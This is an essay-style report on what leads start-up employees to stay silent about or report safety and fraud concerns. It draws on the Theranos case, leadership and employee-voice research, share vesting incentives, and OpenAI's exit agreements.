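Two employees can reason correctly from the same two failures and disagree. One thinks the machine is probably unsound, while the other is still fairly confident in it. An employee who arrives with great faith in the founder needs more evidence before she worries, and patients may get wrong test results in the meantime.

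Faith alone only delays a devoted employee's conclusion that the machine is bad. A founder who controls information can delay it much longer. If someone deletes the records of two of the three failures, she is still 95 percent sure the machine works. A founder who controls how she explains failures can stop her from learning anything from them. If she accepts that careless technicians cause the failures, she will expect them just as often on a sound machine as on a bad one, and a hundred failures will not change her mind about the machine.

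In 2016 the laboratory director Kingshuk Das told Holmes that the Edison devices had apparently never worked. According to the Ninth Circuit, she blamed failures of laboratory control rather than the device, an explanation Das found unsatisfying. An earlier director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that when doctors asked about strange results, he often had to find explanations other than the test's performance.

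The imaginary employees lost confidence more steadily than the real ones, whom Crivelli and colleagues describe as moving back and forth between condoning the fraud and condemning it. At first, employees might explain away an irregularity, play down the possible harm or accept a workaround, while colleagues assured them that the mission required it. As failures, secrecy and harm to customers accumulated, doubts became harder to suppress. Intimidating employees and repeatedly dismissing their concerns could silence them for a while, but it also wore away their trust in the founder.

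Employees who came to condemn the fraud kept evidence, resisted, resigned or reported it. On this account, whistleblowing often comes at the end of a long process, so a year without reports may mean that employees are still making up their minds.

### Belief backed by threats

Tourish and Willmott focus more on what happened to employees who did not believe in the mission. They argue that Holmes and Balwani combined ideology with coercion, and they call the result hegemonic totalism, in which a few people hold the power in an organisation and justify it with a noble ideal that everyone else must at least appear to share.

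At a staff meeting in 2014, after several people had quit or lost their jobs, Holmes said that she was building a religion and that anyone who did not believe should leave. Balwani compared the technology's likely effect on public health with that of antibiotics. Cheung later recalled that she and others "fell in love with the vision of Theranos".

The coercion at Theranos was just as plain. Applicants signed non-disclosure agreements before their interviews. Balwani checked the security logs every day to see when people arrived and left. Dark covers on the cameras hid where they were pointing. Holmes and Balwani fired people they suspected of disloyalty, and the remaining employees called them "the disappeared".

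Tourish and Willmott sensibly conclude that Theranos would not have needed to watch its employees so closely if they had all believed in the mission. They admit that nobody can tell how many employees truly believed and how many were pretending. They suspect that many did both, switching between belief and disbelief without quite noticing.

Pretending to believe in a company's mission can keep people silent almost as well as believing in it. Tourish and Willmott borrow an example from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, of a greengrocer under communism who puts a party slogan in his window without thinking much about it. The authorities take the sign to mean that he will give no trouble. At Theranos, an employee who cheered at a meeting to protect her job would have looked the same as one who meant it, so a colleague with doubts could easily have concluded that she was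 alone in having them.

Tourish and Willmott also identify three forces that limit this kind of control. First, employees do not all share the company's interests or accept its ideal, and some at Theranos resisted even under intense pressure. Second, a company can threaten employees but cannot stop them from leaving. Employees left Theranos, and some talked to journalists and regulators despite the agreements they had signed. Third, a company's ideology covers only part of its employees' lives, and their values from family, religion and education can make them question what their employer asks of them.

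It is much less certain how widely this applies. Tourish and Willmott chose Theranos as an extreme case and conjecture that milder cases are common in modern workplaces. They write in a critical tradition that expects owners and employees to be in conflict, and evidence from one company cannot confirm that expectation.

### When a start-up becomes cultic

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and former president of Y Combinator, remarked approvingly in 2013 that the most successful founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion". In *A conceptualization of the cultic start-up*, Bort and Wiklund ask when such devotion becomes dangerous, and name Theranos as an example, along with the office company WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

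They describe a cultic start-up by four dimensions:

- unmediated charismatic authority: nobody, such as an early employee or a cautious investor, is in a position to question the founder's account of events
- insulated power structure: no one has the information, standing or protection to mount a credible challenge to the founder
- mission as doctrine: people must accept the mission whole, and doubting it counts as disloyalty
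- totalizing entrainment: work takes over employees' friendships, time and sense of who they are, until they can no longer judge the company from outside

Many healthy start-ups have a charismatic founder, centralised decisions, a stirring mission and long hours. Bort and Wiklund therefore propose that a start-up becomes cultic only when these features disable the ways organisations normally correct themselves: employees objecting, leaving, comparing the company with others and speaking freely to one another.

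At Theranos, the test gives a mixed result. Employees did object, but Holmes and Balwani dismissed their concerns or fired them. Many people left, although threats of legal action made it risky for them to say why. The company kept its departments apart, yet Arriola learned of the problems in the Tennessee study from an engineer, and Cheung and Shultz talked to each other. Outside reference points remained the most available, because commercial machines in the same laboratory gave different results for the same blood. When Cheung tested her own blood for vitamin D, the Edison kept showing a deficiency that the conventional machines did not.

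The battery engineer can apply the threshold by asking whether anyone has lost a job for objecting, whether an outside laboratory could examine the packs, and whether engineers on other teams would tell her about their own fires.

Bort and Wiklund used no data, so their paper offers ideas to test. They also define cultic start-ups partly by the loss of self-correction, which would make it true by definition that such companies ignore warnings. Researchers still need to test whether a charismatic founder and a sacred mission make a company more likely to lose its ability to correct itself.

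Their argument about employees fits Theranos less well. They suggest that loneliness, anxiety, the decline of religion and the disruption of the Covid-19 pandemic have made many young workers receptive to cultic companies, and that these vulnerabilities leave people unable to recognise or resist what is happening. Theranos dissolved before the pandemic. Cheung, a new graduate who told the court she had felt "star struck" around Holmes, still reported a failing machine about a month after she started.

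### Separating belief from fear

Cheung's quick report shows how hard it is to attribute silence at Theranos to belief in the mission. Secrecy, dismissals and lawyers were present throughout, and any of them could have kept a sceptic quiet.

What employees say in private should help distinguish belief from fear. A believer sees nothing alarming and will tell even her friends that all is well, while a frightened employee confides in people she trusts but keeps quiet in front of her boss. The joke about "the disappeared" suggests fear. So does Shultz's description of the company as two worlds, which Tourish and Willmott quote. He said that Holmes "was a goddess" in the carpeted offices, while people in the tiled laboratory where he worked knew that nothing worked.

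If Shultz is right, belief was strongest among people who never saw a test fail. Belief in the mission would then explain the confidence of managers and salespeople better than the silence of engineers, who see failures first. But managers and salespeople decide what happens to a warning, so their belief could still discourage an engineer from giving one. Shultz was describing his own impression, though, and he had already turned against the company.

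Much of the evidence has this weakness. Cheung described her love of the vision in 2019, after the company had collapsed, when she might have wanted to explain why she had joined. Holmes's lawyers argued that Cheung had seen only a small part of the company and that managers were trying to fix the errors, as Courthouse News reported. The emails of November 2013 are better evidence because the people who wrote them did not know that the company would collapse. In those emails, executives treated a failed check as a problem to solve quickly, but honest managers would do the same.

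Tourish and Willmott rely heavily on Carreyrou's book, as does McGinn, so their agreement on a fact may only mean that they took it from the same source. Crivelli and colleagues also used private messages and internal emails, which give a better view of what employees thought at the time.

They also put the founder at the centre, and other researchers doubt that she should be the focus. In the University of Exeter's *Focus on ‘personal virtue’ in Theranos scandal overlooks systems failure*, Stephenson argues that investor pressure, governance decisions, media narratives and Silicon Valley culture shaped the outcome together. That fits Cheung's memory of a campus job fair where students queued out of the door to speak to the Theranos recruiter. Her admiration began before she worked for Holmes, and publicity must have produced some of it. Nobody has separated the effect of what Holmes told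 employees from that of what investors and magazines had told everyone.

The Theranos case is fairly strong evidence of how belief in a company's mission can affect employees' judgement of risk. Some employees saw bad results and explained them away for a time, and there is a record of who supplied the explanations. But the case is almost no evidence of how often this happens, because researchers chose Theranos for being a fraud that someone had exposed. A company whose devoted engineers found a fault, reported it and saw it fixed would not have led to Carreyrou's reporting or a federal trial.

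Even for Theranos, nobody knows what share of the employees who saw a danger spoke up, because there is no count of how many saw one. The company had more than 800 employees at its peak, and McGinn describes ten. He picked them because they behaved well, and he notes that others took part in questionable conduct or went along with it.

Belief in the mission may also have led some employees to raise concerns. In his last email to Holmes, Shultz wrote that he felt responsible for telling her what he saw "so we can work toward solutions".

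## Admired leaders and loyal employees

Theranos employees faced a captivating founder, an inspiring cause and the threat of dismissal all at once. Researchers can vary one of these influences in an experiment while keeping the others constant, or at least measure each separately in a large survey. They have used both methods to study admiration for a leader and loyalty to an organisation, which are two parts of the heroic founder narrative. Most of the participants were students or employees of ordinary companies, and few were engineers at funded start-ups. None of the experiments involved a story told to investors.

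### Charisma and hidden emotions

In July 2008 the leadership researcher Jochen Menges went to hear Barack Obama speak to 200,000 people in Berlin. He felt "mesmerized" and expected the crowd to be joyful, but people "were just frozen", he recalls in TED Ideas' *The dark side of charisma* (2017). In *The awestruck effect* (2015), Menges, Kilduff and colleagues tested whether charismatic leaders cause followers to hide what they feel, using several hundred participants at universities and companies in Germany and Switzerland.

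In one experiment, students wrote about either a charismatic leader they remembered or a leader in general. They then watched a film clip of a couple reuniting or of a couple losing a friend, while a camera recorded their faces. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion, whichever clip they saw.

In another study, students imagined that they had worked for a particular boss for six months. Some read about a boss with high or low charisma, others about one who was more or less warm and considerate. They then read that they had presented a demanding project to senior managers, who either loved it or dropped it. Students with a highly charismatic boss reported suppressing their emotions significantly more, whether the news was good or bad.

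Hiding an emotion takes mental effort. According to the University of Cambridge, where Menges worked, this leaves people less able to scrutinise what a leader tells them. An engineer in awe of the founder might accept a weak explanation for a burning battery pack, which would lower q, her estimate of how likely harm is. But Menges and colleagues measured displays of emotion and did not test whether awestruck people judge evidence worse or withhold warnings. An engineer can hide her alarm at a meeting and still report the fire by email.

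The effect also depended on whether leaders paid attention to each person's needs. Those who did tended to encourage followers to show emotion, and a leader can be both charismatic and considerate. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The ‘awestruck effect’* (2015) quotes the study's advice that charismatic leaders might temporarily lower their status.

Founders may pick up some of their charisma from raising money. *The Power and Peril of Awe in Leadership* (McGuire, McAllister and colleagues) lists twelve tactics anyone can learn that make people seem more charismatic. They include telling stories, setting high expectations and expressing confidence that people can meet them. A founder who has practised these on investors will probably use them on staff too.

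### Leaders who feel powerful

A founder everyone admires is likely to feel powerful. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments on how a leader's feeling of power affects a team.

In the first study, 106 undergraduates and MBA students formed 20 teams for a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Each member had different information about matters such as weather, health and supplies. The day before, some of the leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone. Their teammates later estimated that these leaders had talked 33 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the other leaders, which is about an equal share in a team of five. Teammates also rated these leaders as less open to ideas (4.8 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale). Their teams reached 59 percent of their goals, compared with 76 percent for the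 other teams, a very large difference of about 1.4 standard deviations.

The second experiment put 144 people into teams of three to solve a murder mystery. Each member had a few clues that the others lacked, so a team was unlikely to find the murderer unless its members shared them. The engineer is in a similar position if only she has seen the fire. In some teams, one member wore a name tag that read "LEADER". Of these teams, 25 percent named the right suspect when the leader had written about having power, compared with 75 percent when the leader had written about shopping for groceries.

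The same exercise made little difference when the writer had no official title. About 55 percent of teams found the murderer in one condition and 62 percent in the other. People who had written about power came across as more domineering whether or not they wore the name tag, but their teammates let them dominate the conversation only if they wore it. Employees have much more reason to defer to a founder than these teams had to defer to a teammate with a name tag.

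In the third experiment, 152 people in teams of four chose a chief financial officer from three candidates. Some leaders read a reminder that "everyone has something unique to contribute in this task". Without the reminder, none of the teams whose leader had written about power picked the best candidate, compared with 56 percent of the other teams. Among teams whose leader had read it, 50 percent chose correctly in one power condition and 60 percent in the other, so the leader's feeling of power no longer seemed to matter. The evidence that the reminder helped teams choose correctly was only suggestive (p = 0.08), partly because there were only 38 teams. There was stronger evidence that it affected how much the leader talked and how openly members felt they could communicate.

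If a single paragraph of instructions can do this, it would be a remarkably easy way to hear more warnings. But there is reason to wait for other researchers to repeat these experiments. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025, after an internal investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her collaborators who had collected the data for their joint papers, lists her as involved in all three of these experiments. That is not evidence that anything is wrong with them, but the effects are strikingly large for a few sentences of writing.

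The members of these teams withheld clues in a game, perhaps without noticing that the clues mattered. Even if the results hold up, none of them had to tell a leader to stop something.

### Inspiring managers and open managers

In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) studied employees at a chain of casual restaurants. They compared managers' openness, which means showing interest in employees' ideas and taking them seriously, with transformational leadership, in which a leader inspires employees to look beyond their own interests, usually with a vision of the future. The heroic founder narrative describes a transformational leader but often doesn't mention openness.

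The first survey covered 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts, who rated their general manager and reported how often they spoke up. Those who rated their manager higher on openness or transformational leadership reported speaking up more. The second followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Once Detert and Burris controlled for how much these managers had spoken up before, only openness still predicted speaking up. The main reason seemed to be that employees with open managers felt safer doing so.

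The effects were modest. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, leadership explained an additional 6 percent of the variation in voice in the first survey and 2 percent in the second. If leadership made no difference, 50 of every 100 employees with better-than-median leaders would speak up more than the median employee. An effect of 6 percent raises that to roughly 58, and 2 percent to 54 or 55.

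Detert and Burris suggest that openness may matter more in other workplaces, because restaurant employees who dislike their manager can easily take their skills to "the store down the street". An engineer can't move so easily if her skills are specialised and she would lose shares by leaving.

Inspiration might be the weaker signal of whether leaders want to hear concerns. A rousing vision can make employees feel capable, but it can also confine them by settling what everyone is working towards. An employee who is told that the company will change aviation knows which ideas are welcome, but not whether the founder wants to hear about a safety problem such as a fire.

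Most research nevertheless finds that employees of inspiring leaders speak up more. *Could transformational leadership predict employee voice behaviour*, a meta-analysis, pooled 44 correlations from earlier studies, covering 14,473 people, and found an average effect of 0.48 (95 percent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.57). This means that out of 100 employees with more inspiring leaders, about 65 would speak up more than the median employee.

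This is strong evidence against the idea that inspiring leaders silence everyone, though the figure may exaggerate their influence. When employees rate both their leader and their own behaviour, as in the first restaurant survey, those who are happy at work may rate both highly. People who already feel free to speak up may also find their leader more inspiring.

### Ideas and warnings

An effect on how much employees speak up in general may come mostly from suggestions. The battery engineer could feel encouraged to propose better cooling but still be afraid to say that the demonstration flight should not go ahead.

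*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) gives good reason to distinguish suggestions from warnings. Employees who made more suggestions tended to perform better in their jobs, while those who gave more warnings tended to perform worse. This could mean that supervisors mark down people who bring bad news, or that people who are struggling find more to object to. The first explanation would be more worrying for safety, because colleagues would notice and learn to keep quiet.

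In the same meta-analysis, the most important leadership factor for voice in general was the quality of the relationship between employee and supervisor. One might expect employees who get on well with their supervisor to also give more warnings.

MacMillan et al. (2020) found, contrary to their expectations, that employees who had a good relationship with the leader were less likely to send information about threats. Employees who prioritised such messages tended to be of higher rank or to have a strong prevention focus, meaning that they concentrated on avoiding losses and mistakes. MacMillan et al. suggest that organisations may contain "opaque zones", where employees are unlikely to warn leaders and leaders would ignore them if they did.

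It is not clear why a good relationship would have this effect. Someone close to the founder may not want to spoil the relationship, or may assume that the founder already knows. One unexpected result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the findings on voice in general may not apply to warnings. A founder who hears plenty of ideas from trusted employees could easily, and wrongly, conclude that they would also report a hazard such as a fire.

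The Chinese survey by Liang, Farh and Farh is consistent with this. It linked warnings mainly to psychological safety and suggestions to a sense of obligation. An inspiring leader might strengthen that obligation without making anyone feel safer.

*Do I feel elevated* shows that people can admire a leader and still speak up to that leader. It surveyed 313 leader-follower pairs in Chinese organisations. Followers of humble leaders reported more elevation, the uplifting feeling people get from seeing someone act virtuously, and those who felt more elevation also tended to speak up more. These are correlations, and the paper notes that Confucian ideals of virtue may have made humility especially impressive to the participants. Heroic founder narratives, however, encourage people to admire the founder's superior judgement rather than humility.

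### Misconduct out of loyalty

Identifying with a company can lead employees to act unethically for its benefit. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, call this unethical pro-organizational behavior. An engineer at the battery start-up would be engaging in it if, to help the company, she falsely told a customer that all twelve packs had passed their tests.

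Umphress and colleagues predicted that employees who identified strongly with their organisation would engage in more misconduct, especially if they also strongly believed that people should repay favours (positive reciprocity beliefs). In two field studies, strong identification was associated with more misconduct among employees who held these beliefs strongly.

Employees of a start-up may feel they owe the founder a lot. The founder may have given them their first serious job, shares in the company and responsibilities that a large manufacturer would have kept for someone older. This is a guess, though, and Umphress and colleagues studied misconduct rather than silence. An engineer who refuses to lie to a customer could still not raise a safety concern with her boss.

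In BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, Bingham cites the energy company Enron as an example of a "high-mission, strong-values organization" that went wrong. He argues that misconduct meant to help a company tends to escalate until someone exposes it, and then harms the company.

Stronger attachment may also discourage disagreement. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harm high identification can do, describes people who over-identify with their organisation and depend on belonging to it for almost all their needs. They may suppress disagreement, support unethical behaviour and work too much. A young engineer who has moved cities for the company, and whose friends all work there, could be at risk of over-identifying. The review also notes that most researchers take an overwhelmingly positive view of identification.

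One reason for that positive view is that people usually complain to organisations they care about. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that dissatisfied people can either leave or speak up, and that loyalty makes them more likely to stay and try to improve things. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) applies this to employees, treating loyalty as psychological attachment to the organisation and exit as detachment from it, which can happen long before someone resigns. An engineer who is already looking for another job has less reason to take on the difficult task of persuading the founder to cancel a flight.

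Evidence also suggests that employees speak up more when they feel responsible. Of the work attitudes Chamberlin and colleagues compared, felt responsibility was the dominant predictor of voice in general. It differs from identification, since a contractor can feel responsible for a battery without caring much about the company. But a person who treats the company's failures as her own probably feels responsible for preventing them.

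### When the company breaks its promise

Loyalty may also lead an employee to disclose concerns outside the company. *Legitimacy Perceptions Amid Institutional Pluralism*, a 2025 case study of the hype around one entrepreneurial venture, examines how hype can lead to such disclosures. It also develops a model of how quickly a hyped venture can gain and lose legitimacy, its standing as an acceptable business.

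The model centres on decoupling, a gap between how an organisation presents itself and what it does. At first, hype makes people excited about a new business model that seems to solve an old problem, and the venture quickly gains legitimacy. But some of its practices may contradict what the study calls core institutional logics, the basic principles by which people in a field judge what is right, such as putting patients first in medicine. If they do, hype triggers moral questioning, whistleblowing and moral panic, and the venture loses its legitimacy faster than it otherwise would.

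Suppose the battery company has been skipping a slow heat test. While nobody has heard of the company, the engineer may see this as a shortcut it will fix before anyone flies. Then the founder appears on magazine covers and promises that families will fly on these batteries next summer. The same shortcut now contradicts a promise to the public and breaks aviation's basic rule that a company must show an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. More people could also get hurt, so B, the value she places on preventing harm, goes up.

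An engineer who joined because she wanted safe electric flight may feel that the company has betrayed that cause and that calling the regulator would serve it, while a colleague who never believed the company's promise might not care.

This account of her motives goes further than the study, which explains the venture's changing legitimacy, not the whistleblowers' loyalties. It also comes from a single case. More whistleblowing does not necessarily mean that employees are more willing to speak up in general. They may go to outsiders because hype has made it harder to raise concerns with the founder, in which case whistleblowing would increase while early warnings inside the company became rarer.

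### The founder's response and the object of loyalty

Two conditions seem to determine whether admiration and loyalty make engineers more or less willing to raise concerns. The first is whether the leader invites dissent, and the restaurant research is the best evidence for it. Saying that dissent is welcome is probably not enough. Detert and Burris distinguish managers who merely claim to be open, for example by having an open-door policy, from those whose behaviour clearly welcomes employees speaking up. A founder who asks every Monday which packs failed shows engineers that a fire is worth reporting, whereas an open-door policy leaves them to decide that for themselves.

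The inequality from the first section illustrates the difference. With the original invented numbers, the left side was 6, the right side was 5, and the engineer spoke up. Suppose she now admires the founder so much that she would hate to disappoint him, and S, the social cost of speaking, rises from 1 to 3. The right side becomes 7 and she stays silent. If the founder then starts asking about failed tests, she may think a warning is more likely to work. If that raises p from 0.3 to 0.4, the left side becomes 8 and she speaks up, even though she admires him as much as before.

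The other condition is whether she is loyal to the founder or to the company's purpose. McGuire and colleagues theorise that awe makes people feel smaller and identify with something larger than themselves, and that a leader may influence what that larger thing is. In their theory, leaders who see themselves mainly as separate individuals encourage hero worship. Those who see themselves as part of a group encourage favouritism towards that group, and those who see themselves as part of humanity encourage followers to help people in general. An engineer in awe of a leader might therefore protect the founder, the company or the passengers.

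McGuire and colleagues also expect people who believe that one side can gain only if another loses (zero-sum beliefs) to feel more allegiance to their leader or group and less concern for everyone else. If they are right, a founder who describes the business as a war could make employees less inclined to think about passengers. The theory is untested, and this second condition has much less support than the first. Tyler Shultz's last email to Holmes, in which he still hoped to work towards solutions, fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because a single email could fit many others.

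Researchers could test both conditions by asking engineers at funded start-ups how loyal they feel to the founder and, separately, to the company's goal, such as safe flight. They could then describe a failed test, vary whether the founder has asked for bad news, and ask the engineers whether they would report the failure and to whom. If the founder has asked, engineers with either kind of loyalty would probably be willing to tell him. If he has not, those loyal to him would probably mostly keep quiet, while those loyal to safe flight would be more willing to call the regulator.

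## Shares, vesting and exit agreements

An engineer who feels no loyalty to the founder may still own part of the company. Start-ups pay employees partly in shares because they are short of cash and want people to stay. When investors believe a bigger story about the future and pay more for a share, the engineer's stake is also worth more, at least on paper. In the inequality, this raises L, the loss that retaliation would bring. But ownership also gives her a financial reason to prevent a disaster, which would lower the share price.

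### What an employee owns

A stock option is a contract that lets an employee buy a fixed number of shares at a fixed price. Cable (2025), in *Stock Options of Adhesion*, describes the usual terms at American start-ups. The price is what a share was worth when the company granted the option, so the employee profits only if the shares later rise in value. She also earns the right to buy through vesting, the schedule by which promised shares or options become hers. Typically a quarter vests after one year, and the rest vests monthly over the next three years.

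Two people at the same test stand can have very different amounts at stake. Suppose the battery engineer has options on 50,000 shares at $2 each, and investors have just paid $42 a share. On paper she is $2 million ahead. A colleague who joined last week, with options at $42, has gained nothing yet. If the share price halved, the engineer would lose slightly more than half her gain, while her colleague's options would not be worth using.

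If the engineer resigns or the company dismisses her after two years, she loses the unvested half. She usually has 90 days to buy the vested shares or give them up. Buying them would cost $50,000 in cash, and she might also owe tax on a paper gain of $1 million with no market for the shares. An engineer without savings can therefore lose her vested options along with her job.

Older start-ups increasingly grant restricted stock units instead. These are promises of the shares themselves, so they keep some value even if the price falls.

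Employees of private companies can sell their shares only occasionally, often in a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy them at a set price. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have cashed out US$14 billion. If a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, a lock-up agreement usually stops employees from selling for the first few months. An engineer who expects to sell in three weeks has a reason to delay raising a safety concern until after the sale.

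### What employees think their shares are worth

L depends on what the engineer believes she could lose, and many employees know little about their shares. Cable cites a survey of Israeli start-up employees in which 66 percent did not know what percentage of the company their options represented. In *Equity illusions* (2025), Aran and Murciano-Goroff found that employees commonly respond to economically irrelevant signals and misinterpret important ones. Cable notes that one such illusion is to value a larger number of shares more highly even when they make up no larger a fraction of the company.

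A headline valuation can mislead too. Suppose the battery company has 50 million shares and is valued at $2.1 billion, or $42 a share. Investors paid $400 million for half the shares, with the right to get that money back first if someone buys the company. If a rival buys it for $500 million, the investors take their $400 million, leaving $100 million for the other 25 million shares, or $4 each. After paying $2 a share, the engineer makes $100,000. The company's value has fallen by about three quarters, but her gain has fallen by 95 percent.

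An engineer who takes the headline at face value may keep quiet to protect money she was never likely to receive. Or she may underestimate how much she would lose from even a moderate fall, and so how much she stands to gain from preventing an accident. Both are guesses, because Aran and Murciano-Goroff studied how employees value their pay, not whether they raise safety concerns. The question of pay does concern engineers, who made up 27 percent of start-up hires in late 2023, more than any other group.

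### When ownership favours speaking up

We can apply the inequality to the engineer's $2 million stake. If she sees a 10 percent chance that the company will retaliate and she will lose all of it, speaking up has an expected cost of $200,000, not counting her salary or the social consequences.

Suppose she also sees a 20 percent chance of a failure that would halve the value of her shares, and a 20 percent chance that speaking up would prevent it. Her expected financial gain from speaking up is 0.2 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $40,000, which leaves a net cost of $160,000. Since the warning has a 4 percent chance of preventing the failure, preventing the harm must be worth a further $4 million to her ($160,000 ÷ 0.04) before she speaks.

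More generally, if V is the value of her stake and f is the share of it that a failure would destroy, she speaks when

**q × p × (B + f × V) > r × V**

The table changes one or more assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected cost of speaking | Expected gain on her shares | What preventing the harm must be worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $40,000 | $4 million |
| A failure would make the shares worthless | $200,000 | $80,000 | $3 million |
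| The company can take only the unvested half | $100,000 | $40,000 | $1.5 million |
| The chance of retaliation is 2 percent | $40,000 | $40,000 | Nothing |
| The company cannot take any of her shares | $0 | $40,000 | Nothing |
| A failure would make the shares worthless, and both q and p are 50 percent | $200,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |

Money alone favours speaking when q × p × f is greater than r. The size of the stake, V, does not affect this condition because it appears on both sides of the comparison, but a larger stake strengthens whichever incentive is already there. With the original assumptions, an engineer with $200,000 in shares would need to value prevention at $400,000, a tenth of the amount for the engineer with $2 million.

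Shares give an employee a reason to raise safety concerns if she is sure to keep them, but mostly a reason to stay silent if the company can take them away. By this reasoning, an employee whose options have all vested and who has already bought the shares should be freer to warn than one who is halfway through vesting.

The example leaves out some costs. If her warning works, the demonstration flight will be late, and investors may pay less for the company. A 5 percent drop in the price would cost her $100,000. With a 20 percent chance that the warning works, the expected cost is $20,000, which halves her financial gain. Her colleagues also own shares and would profit if she prevented a crash, but only she would risk her job, so each of them might reasonably hope that someone else will speak.

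### Options at companies that misreported their accounts

The best-known evidence that companies can use shares to discourage whistleblowing comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined 784 shareholder lawsuits involving 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. Misreporting usually overstates a company's performance, which raises the share price, so employees with options profit until someone exposes it.

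Companies that misreported their finances granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at similar companies that did not. According to Fortune (2017), the misreporting companies granted 14 percent more while they were misreporting than in other years. Among these companies, those where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37 percent of their shares, compared with 2.44 percent at those without a whistleblower. Call and colleagues concluded that companies were giving employees an incentive to stay quiet.

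Sloan (2016), in a discussion of the paper, called this evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial" and in several respects puzzling, and argued that further research had to rule out other explanations. For example, fast-growing companies may both grant many options and face pressure to invent results. An ambitious investor narrative could then lead to generous grants and false accounts without anyone trying to buy silence. Options for the whole workforce would also be a wasteful bribe, since most employees probably don't know that the accounts are false.

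*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that when ordinary employees receive substantial equity grants, the people who monitor a company seem to pay more attention to the quality of its financial reporting. Broad employee ownership may therefore attract scrutiny as well as discourage complaints.

Call and colleagues studied financial misconduct and ordinary employees, not physical danger and engineers. The incentive could be similar at the battery company, where the share price also depends on investors believing a claim that a test result contradicts. But the engineer has a stronger financial reason to speak, because a bad battery pack could catch fire on its first flight, while a false revenue figure may go unnoticed for years.

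### Experiments with options and restricted stock

An experiment can vary the terms of the options while keeping the misconduct the same. In the working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received options, mostly managers and executives. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets to inflate profits. Options make up about 80 percent of the department manager's yearly pay.

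In some versions, a quarter of the options vested the next day, and in others nothing vested for four years. The share price was always $30, but the manager's options had an exercise price of either $20, which would bring an immediate profit, or $40, which would not. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

Average willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, when the options were profitable and about to vest. It was 5.80 when they were unprofitable and years from vesting, and the other averages in the paper imply a little under 5.5 for the two remaining combinations. So the people with the most to lose immediately were the most willing to report, the opposite of what we would expect if valuable options simply discouraged reporting. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that these people want to stop the damage to the company at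 once.

Another explanation is less admirable. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65 percent said they would sell their shares after discovering the fraud. 85 percent said they knew this was insider trading, which is illegal. They split evenly on whether to sell before or after reporting.

A separate group of 216 salaried employees, who read about a manager without options, averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for the option group. The difference was not statistically significant, which Scheetz and colleagues take as support for Sloan's doubts. But 57 percent of the separate group had held options at some point, which weakens the comparison. People also find it easier to promise to report an imaginary fraud than to report a real one. In addition, the hotline was anonymous, which removes much of the fear of retaliation. In the worked example, ownership discourages speaking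 mainly because the company might take the shares away, and anonymity makes that less likely.

Results for other kinds of shares also depend on whether employees can sell them. Scheetz and colleagues report that Rose, Brink and Norman found less whistleblowing among managers with unrestricted stock than those with restricted stock. Managers can sell unrestricted stock before bad news comes out, so they have less reason to care what happens to the company afterwards. An upcoming tender offer might affect the engineer in the same way.

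*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that whistleblowing tended to increase with longer vesting periods in public companies, but with shorter ones in private companies. Most start-ups are private, so this fits the idea that their employees speak more freely when less of their stake is unvested. But the research was about reporting misconduct in general, and none of these experiments involved reporting a physical hazard.

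Comparisons with other people's pay may also affect whether employees speak up. Harvard Business Review's *Big CEO-Employee Pay Gaps Encourage Whistleblowing* (2025) summarises research linking large pay gaps between chief executives and employees to more whistleblowing. Perhaps employees who feel underpaid are less willing to protect executives, or perhaps companies with large gaps have more misconduct to report. A founder's stake can be hundreds of times larger than an engineer's, so a rising valuation could increase her resentment as well as the value of her shares. Nobody has tested this at start-ups where pay consists largely of shares.

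### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the worked example, vested shares make it easier to raise concerns because the company can't take them back. But OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had exit terms that put vested equity at risk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to agree never to criticise the company. According to the passage that Willison quotes, even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

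Hasnain quotes an OpenAI separation letter, obtained by Vox, that required people with vested units to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep them. The agreement was confidential and included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tried to work out who was still bound, reproduces parts of the text. Signatories had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and were liable for any damage OpenAI suffered if they broke the agreement.

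According to the post, OpenAI threatened either to take the equity back or to make it unsellable. Shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't take part in tender offers, so the second threat was also serious. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity. By his own estimate, this was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, and he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He refused so that he would be free to criticise OpenAI later, and he believed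 at the time that this meant giving up the money.

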